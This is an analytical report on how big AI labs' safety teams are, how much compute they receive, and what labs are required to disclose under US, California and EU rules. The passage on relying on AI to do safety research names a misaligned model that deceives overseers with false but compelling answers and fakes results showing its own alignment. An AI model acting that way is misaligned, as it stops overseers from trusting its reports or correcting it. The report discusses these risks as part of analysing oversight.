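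A target that broad is also easy to game. A company could reach one-third without starting any new projects, by relabelling its content filters, product testing and research that makes the model more reliable as safety work. The proposal would be more useful with a separate minimum for work that has no immediate use in a product.

### Does a bigger team make a lab safer?

Weak evidence suggests that headcount and safety go together. Anthropic, which probably has the most specialists, came first in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, which had two or three people on its safety team for most of 2025, got a failing grade. These grades appear in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

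But the comparison covers only a few companies, and the institute looked for a safety team when it reviewed xAI, so the grades aren't independent of headcount. xAI also fell from fourth in the previous edition to seventh, but its team was already tiny in 2025, so a shrinking headcount probably doesn't explain much of the fall.

Headcount is a poor guide partly because some safety research also makes models more useful or more powerful. If a safety researcher finds a better way to supervise a model on tasks that people struggle to check, the lab can catch more of the model's mistakes, but it can also train the model on harder tasks. Axios points out that the capabilities that make AI valuable also make advanced systems harder to contain. If a new safety method gives a lab the confidence to build a much stronger model a year earlier, it could increase the overall risk.

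The overlap is partly useful, because labs adopt safety methods more readily when customers also benefit, and a method has to be used to protect anyone. But new hires matter most in work with little commercial reward, such as looking for hidden misalignment in a model that customers already like, because labs will probably fund profitable safety research without any pressure. Counting the two kinds of research separately would therefore be more informative than giving a total, although many projects would be hard to classify.

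Safety researchers also need the authority to act on what they find. At OpenAI, the four members of Kolter's board committee can block a model's release, which gives them more formal power over releases than the company's roughly 200 safety staff. Kokotajlo told Goldman in 2024 that the people at OpenAI who thought mainly about AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". The Superalignment team couldn't get the chips it wanted even with a co-founder in charge, and hiring more researchers wouldn't have fixed that shortage.

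A safety team can lose authority without losing staff. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified levels of danger, Axios reports. A firm commitment means that development pauses if an evaluator finds that a model has reached one of those levels. Without it, the evaluator can only advise, and the company's leaders can decide to continue. Dario Amodei has defended Anthropic's changes as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. He may be right that a rigid rule written in 2023 would suit the models of 2026 badly, but flexibility also leaves the decision to people who have a commercial reason to continue.

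One argument about authority, however, favours larger teams. Kokotajlo warned of groupthink at the labs, because what employees consider reasonable depends on what most of their colleagues believe and on everyone's incentives. He thought it unsurprising that each company concludes humanity will benefit if it wins the race. If he is right, a safety team's share of the research staff affects which risks seem normal to everyone else. Thirty safety researchers among a hundred colleagues are harder to dismiss as pessimists than three, even if they have no more formal power.

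A lab could report how often its safety team has delayed a release, for how long, and how many of the team's requests for compute the company refused. Outsiders would learn more about the team's influence from these figures than from another exact headcount.

### Can computing power replace people?

AI agents now do part of the labs' research, so a lab may be able to increase its safety research by buying compute instead of hiring. In November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of what extra safety compute might achieve. The model doesn't include the number of researchers, and its result depends entirely on the share of compute that goes to safety.

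The imaginary lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Over 18 months, its AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The danger that people permanently lose control of AI rises as the models become more capable.

Part of the danger builds up with every month that the lab runs a model at a given level of capability. The other part comes from each step up in capability, however slowly the lab takes it. Safety research produces knowledge, which Gan writes as S, and this reduces both parts by the same proportion:

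hazard = (danger from time + danger from progress) × e^(−S)

Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Knowledge accumulates at a rate that depends on s, the share of all compute that goes to safety:

growth of S per month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

The first half in the brackets represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab finds out by studying the models its customers already use. The second half needs compute and has diminishing returns, so a lab must quadruple its safety share of compute to double that part. The table applies the formula to several safety shares, assuming that the extra compute is taken from customers and that capability research continues at full speed.

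| Safety share of all compute | Speed of safety learning | Hazard after 18 months, compared with having no safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 46% |
| 5% (baseline) | 1 | 21% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 15% |
| 15% | 1.37 | 12% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 10% |

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, but the benefit compounds, and the final hazard is more than a quarter lower. Knowledge also protects the lab as soon as the lab has it, so Gan finds that a lab should do more of its safety research early. If customers give up about two months' worth of services over the 18 months, and the lab spends the freed compute on safety early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

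These percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan set the 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%, a drop also based on that group's judgement. If a year's pause would achieve much less, so would safety compute. The model also assumes that knowledge gained on weaker systems still applies to stronger ones, and that the danger ends after 18 months. If new models make old safety methods useless, early research is worth much less.

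The 5% is also an assumption. It is a share of all compute, including compute used to serve customers, and equals about 9% of the imaginary lab's research compute. Anthropic's share is lower, at 6% of its research compute, or about 4% of its total. Because returns diminish, a lab that starts from a lower share gains more from each extra chip than the imaginary lab does.

Whether safety compute should come from customers or capability research depends on how the chips can be used after the 18 months. If customers could use all the chips that capability research no longer needs by then, they benefit from the research finishing sooner, and taking the compute from them loses less value than slowing the research down. If they couldn't use those chips, delay does them little harm, and capability research should give up some compute too. The answer also changes if capability research takes more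 than about 64% of a lab's compute. Anthropic could be above or below that level, since research of all kinds probably takes 60 to 73% of its compute spending.

The same equations can be used to make a rough estimate of the one-third proposal's effects. The imaginary lab uses 55% of its compute for safety and capability research combined, so a third of that is about 18% of all its compute. If the lab took the extra safety compute entirely from capability research, safety learning would be 46% faster and the most capable AI would arrive about 1.8 months later. By then the hazard at that level of capability would be roughly 60% lower than under the 5% baseline. The AI Futures Project assumes that a rival needs about a year to catch up, so on these assumptions a leading lab could adopt the proposal and stay ahead.

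That result is encouraging, but it leaves out the people who would have to use the extra compute. A hundred researchers can't necessarily design three or four times as many useful experiments with more chips. The Greenblatt model of AI progress includes labour and gives it slightly more weight than compute. AI agents could design many of the experiments, in which case compute would replace some of the hiring.

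Relying on AI to do safety research is risky. Bengio and colleagues warn that more capable systems can get past weak oversight by producing answers that are false but compelling. If a misaligned model ran experiments on its own alignment, it could produce results that wrongly showed it was aligned, and someone would have to notice the error. The more safety research AI does, the more a lab needs people who can check it, so the number of safety researchers is still worth knowing even if it becomes a poor measure of the total effort.

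### How many people work on comparable problems?

People often compare AI safety with other fields because its number of researchers looks so small beside them. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one reader suggested a comparison with jobs that address climate change. Another objected that the official definition of "green jobs" mostly covers work that isn't research. A solar panel installer is more like an engineer who maintains a safety filter than like an alignment researcher.

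Another comment in the thread offered several large scientific and engineering projects instead. The commenter got all the headcounts except the Apollo programme's from ChatGPT with web search, and gave no original source for any of them. They are good enough to distinguish hundreds of people from thousands, but not for finer comparisons.

| Project | People, according to the comment | Main problem with the comparison |
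|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 2020 | About 2,000 researchers, plus 3,000 in manufacturing and logistics | The goal was clear and a trial could show success |
| Human Genome Project, 1990 to 2003 | About 3,000 researchers at some 20 centres | The work divided easily |
| ITER fusion experiment, since 2006 | About 2,000 engineers and scientists, 5,000 people in all | Much of the work is construction |
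| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider, since 1994 | About 3,000 researchers on site, 15,000 collaborators | Collaborators may work only part-time on it |
| Apollo programme | About 400,000 | Most of them weren't researchers |

The 2020 vaccine effort shows that companies can put thousands of people on an urgent problem when they want to, but not that thousands would solve alignment in a year. Vaccine researchers could run a trial to see whether vaccinated people fell ill less often, whereas nobody has an equivalent test for whether a very capable AI will stay under control. The count for 2020 also leaves out the earlier scientists whose work made such a fast vaccine possible.

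The Human Genome Project is the best case for adding people, because each centre could sequence its own part of the genome. Some safety work can be divided up in the same way, including dangerous-capability tests for different subjects, but working out what alignment means for a system more capable than its developers can't. It's also unclear whether 3,000 people worked on the genome at once or in total over 13 years, which would make a large difference to the comparison with a yearly count of full-time researchers.

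ITER has been going for about 20 years, which shows that a big staff doesn't guarantee a quick result. Part-timers are hard to count at CERN, as they are at the AI labs. Building rockets takes far more workers than researching them, so Apollo mainly shows how much a government will spend on a goal it considers urgent. At the other extreme, the commenter mentions Newton, who worked out the law of gravitation alone.

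The commenter concludes that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. McAleese counted 604 people in the whole technical field, only 85 of them at the three largest labs, so by that estimate the field would have to grow several times over. But we can't tell how many people a project needed from the fact that it hired thousands and succeeded. Half as many might have been enough, or similar projects may have failed with just as many. Another reader replied that even if a few thousand could be enough, having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many. Bengio and colleagues make the same argument about preparing too late or too early. This is a good reason to start expanding before anyone knows the right number, but it doesn't help determine what that number is.

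Aviation and nuclear power resemble the labs more closely in one respect, because their safety staff work for companies that want to keep their products in use. But a headcount from those industries would still be misleading, because many of their safety staff inspect equipment and apply established rules. Their equivalents at the labs would be the people who run routine tests, not those who invent them.

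Aviation offers a better lesson in how companies show that they have done enough about safety. Bengio and colleagues recommend the safety case, a practice used in aviation, medical devices and defence software. The developer has to identify the hazards, describe what it has done about each one, and argue from evidence that the system will stay within agreed limits. Government experts and outside auditors then check the argument, and the developer is liable if its claims are false.

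Under this approach, a regulator wouldn't need to decide how many safety researchers a lab should have. A lab could release its model only if its researchers made a convincing case that it was safe, whether there were 50 of them or 500. The number needed would probably rise with each generation of models, since it's easier to show that a system is safe when it can't do much. This approach is the most sensible way to decide whether a team is too small, but it depends on having auditors who can recognise a bad argument, and they would come from the same small pool of experts as the labs' researchers.

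### Can a safety team make a dangerous project look safe?

A more radical criticism is that a large safety team can do harm by making a reckless company look responsible. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They write that the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

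The signatories include the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. By 24 November there were more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. They can't all want the same remedy, since some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

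Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the Center for AI Safety's three main charges against Anthropic: it warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitment to pause on its own, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the gap between Anthropic's branding and conduct a "disconnect". The Center has received grants from the OpenAI Foundation, which controls Anthropic's main rival, so it isn't a neutral observer, but readers can check the charges without relying on it.

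A respected safety team helps make Anthropic's branding believable, though none of these charges is about the team's size. A talented engineer who would refuse to work for a careless company might join one with a hundred safety researchers, and then work on making its models more powerful. Politicians might also regulate such a company more gently. If these effects are large, hiring another safety researcher could add more danger, by speeding up the development of powerful models, than the researcher's own work removes.

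Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to the statement, but Amodei had answered similar criticisms from Nathan Calvin the month before. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company shows it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone else. He thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier. Besides the costly choices already mentioned, Mowshowitz lists Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies based in China and its contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei concedes the company has made some mistakes.

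Amodei and his critics both think that Anthropic's reputation for safety gives it influence and that the company is trying to stay at the frontier. They disagree about whether its presence there makes the other labs more careful or just adds another fast competitor. The evidence so far is mixed. Amodei can point to the state safety law that Anthropic helped to pass in California, but four leading labs, including his own, have weakened their promises to pause, which counts against the idea of a race to the top.

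xAI is a useful test of the credibility objection, because it had almost no safety team to lend it respectability. It still attracted engineers, built one of the world's largest collections of AI chips and released increasingly capable models. A company can evidently race without a safety team, so dissolving Anthropic's would be a poor way to stop it. The objection is more persuasive as advice to people deciding where to work or which company to trust. They should ask what the safety team has managed to stop, and give the company little credit for its size.

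## What must labs disclose about safety staff and spending?

No known US or EU law requires a lab to publish how many safety researchers it employs or how much it spends on their work. US securities law, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act come closest, but a lab can comply with all three without disclosing either number.

### US securities law

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their "human capital resources, including the number of persons employed" to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to the extent that this is material to understanding the business as a whole (Item 101 of the SEC's disclosure rules, *Subpart 229.100*). Roughly, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important.

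Anthropic's prospectus gives the total number of employees. The company would have to give a breakdown only under a vaguer part of the rule. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Five Years of Evolving Form 10-K Human Capital Disclosures* explains that a company must also disclose any workforce measures or targets its managers focus on in running the business. If Anthropic's executives had a target for the number of safety researchers, an investor could argue that the company should disclose it, since Anthropic presents safety as a large part of what makes it different. But the company makes the first judgement about what is material, and it could reply that a group of about 100 people out of 5,300 isn't.

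The argument is even weaker for Alphabet, Google's parent company, because DeepMind's main safety team is a tiny fraction of Alphabet's workforce. A lab that has never sold securities to the public doesn't have to file a description at all.

Safety budgets are no easier to find in company filings. US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense, but they don't require it to split the total by subject.

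The SEC adopted the workforce rule in August 2020 by three votes to two. Lawyers expected the SEC to add more specific requirements over the next four years, but these "never materialized", according to *Human Capital Disclosure* (2026), a retrospective on TheCorporateCounsel.net. The SEC now seems more interested in cutting disclosure. JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K* reports that the SEC asked for comments by 13 April 2026 on how companies could avoid disclosing immaterial information. The SEC's November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), covers executives' pay and doesn't list Item 101 among the rules it would amend, so the 2020 wording still appears to be in force.

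### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The framework must cover internal governance, but the developer doesn't have to say how many people do the work or what they cost. For example, a lab could write that "a dedicated team evaluates every model" without giving the team's size.

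The law may even discourage labs from giving numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A lab that promised to keep at least 100 safety researchers could risk a fine if 10 of them resigned. It would be harder to show that a lab had broken a promise of "appropriate staffing". The maximum fine is only about the yearly cost of one safety researcher, but a public finding that a lab had broken its promise could do more damage.

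Published safety frameworks are vague about staffing and much else. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, the function that would normally check a company's claims about its own staff.

### The EU's code of practice

According to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. None of these duties includes publishing staff numbers or spending. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine companies that break them.

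The EU's code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) stresses that the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in another way that it does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for American legislation with some duties similar to the code's.

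The code comes closer to addressing safety budgets than either American law does. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to giving the people who manage systemic risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power, but sets no minimum for any of these. A lab with five evaluators could therefore argue that five are appropriate, and a regulator would have to show why they aren't.

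Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can also ask for more information. The office might therefore learn the size of a safety team while the public does not. It could easily send the same one-page questionnaire to every covered company, because the chapter's chairs assumed there would be only about 5 to 15, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### What companies tell the AI Safety Index

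For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute already uses a questionnaire to ask each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work and give the approximate number of full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers on each. It defines technical safety work by examples, such as interpretability, scalable oversight and dangerous-capability evaluations. It also asks companies to separate immediate product safety, such as filters and defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), from longer-term research.

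Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition answered the survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The previous edition also had five respondents, out of eight companies, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called a win for transparency. The 2026 answers to the question about teams were as follows.

| Company | Teams named | Number of technical staff |
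|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | None given |
| OpenAI | Safety systems and alignment, with eight subteams and projects | None given |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | None given |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team, and an AI security team | None given |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" |

Z.ai was the only company to give a number, which was ten. It described its Safety Center's work as immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers, so a strict count of safety researchers might include few or none of the ten. DeepMind gave no number, which is odd because a member of its safety team had given a range of 30 to 50 in an online comment two years earlier.

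OpenAI's long list could make its staff look larger than it is. Eight subteams and projects might have eighty people between them or twenty, since one researcher can work on several. The list also went out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and by the end of July Heidecke, whom OpenAI had named as a leader, had left and the preparedness team had been reorganised.

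Companies lose little by not disclosing how many safety staff they have. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, the highest grade in that category, without giving a number. The category has ten indicators, including whether a company engages with the survey, but none is specifically about staff numbers. A separate indicator for answering the staffing question would give companies a reason to compete on disclosure, and the institute wouldn't have to collect any new data.

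The question needs one fix, because companies are asked to report full-time equivalents but also to count each person once, under their primary team. A researcher who spends three days a week on alignment and two on product work could therefore count as 0.6 or 1, depending on which instruction the company follows.

### Anthropic's measures and outside evaluators

The three measures Anthropic proposed in September 2026 include how a lab allocates its compute, but not how many people work on safety. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators, who will verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like these. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported this commitment on 12 September, five days before Anthropic proposed the measures.

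The first evaluators started soon afterwards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic set out conditions for evaluators, including that they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. None of this requires anyone to report the size of a safety team, though an evaluator with employee-like access could probably find it out quickly.

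Publishing this information might be harder. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

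That reason for secrecy doesn't apply well to headcount. A rival that learned Anthropic had 100 safety researchers would learn nothing about how to train a stronger model. Compute is more sensitive, and Anthropic's October update cites it as an example of information the company can't always share. But a lab can publish the percentage of its compute that goes to safety without revealing how many chips it has, and Anthropic has already published that percentage for one week.

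### How a published number could mislead

The easiest way for a lab to raise its safety headcount is to reclassify existing staff. Suppose a lab has 1,000 research staff, of whom 100 work on safety, and it moves another 60 from a product reliability group into the safety department. The safety share rises from 10% to 16%, although everyone is doing the same work as before. A year-on-year comparison would reveal this only if the lab also recalculated last year's figure under the new definition.

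Ordinary product work is harder to spot because much of it protects users. If a lab counts the people who rerun tests and maintain filters as researchers, it can report a growing research team even as fewer people look for problems nobody yet knows how to solve.

A lab can also inflate its reported safety share by choosing when to measure it. For example, a lab might normally give safety 5 of every 100 research chips. If a training run using 45 of the other chips stops for a week and the lab rents those chips to customers, safety has 5 of the remaining 55, or 9%. A snapshot of that week would nearly double the apparent share. Averages over a quarter or a year are much harder to manipulate. Headcounts have a milder version of the problem, since a lab could count its staff just after a group of temporary fellows arrives.

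Some labs would meet a staffing target honestly and still do little more safety research. Fifty new graduates count the same as fifty experienced researchers, and neither group can do much if the lab refuses them compute. Publishing staff and compute figures together helps, because a lab that expanded its safety team cheaply would show a rising headcount but a flat or falling share of compute for safety.

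A target could also push a lab to move safety researchers out of the teams that train its models, where they may have more influence, to make its safety department look larger. Counting people by the main purpose of their job, whichever team they are in, would remove that incentive.

Finally, the most careful lab may look the worst because it counts less work as safety. Until labs use the same definition, ranking them by their own figures would favor those with looser definitions, such as one that includes the mixed work Anthropic left out of its compute estimate.

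### A minimum useful disclosure

A useful disclosure could fit on one page. It would define safety research, give examples of work the lab doesn't count, and then list figures like these, which are for an invented lab.

| | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2025, same definition |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability, FTEs | 50 | 40 |
| Evaluation research, FTEs | 30 | 25 |
| Safeguards research, FTEs | 20 | 10 |
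| Total safety research, FTEs | 100 | 75 |
| Mixed safety and capability work, FTEs | 40 | 35 |
| All research staff, FTEs | 1,000 | 600 |
| Safety share of research staff | 10% | 12.5% |
| Safety share of R&D compute, average over the year | 6% | 7% |
| Mixed work's share of R&D compute | 5% | 4% |

A reader could see that the safety team grew by a third but the rest of the research staff grew faster. Mixed work is listed separately, so a reader with a broader definition of safety research can include it and get 14% of research staff instead of 10%. The disclosure has to include total research staff because the lab could otherwise truthfully announce only that it had hired 25 more safety researchers.

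Disclosing these figures would take modest work. A lab already knows who is on each team, and managers could estimate how part-timers divide their week. Compute is harder to track because someone has to label the jobs, but Anthropic has shown that a rough estimate is possible.

An outside evaluator could check the headcount without publishing any names. The evaluator would pick 20 people at random from the list of 100 safety researchers, ask what each had worked on in the past few months, and compare the answers with their documents and compute jobs. This would test whether a loose definition of safety work had inflated the count. If 20 of the 100 were doing product work, the chance of picking none of them would be under 1%. The evaluator should also sample people the lab left off the list, since a very strict definition can hide safety work.
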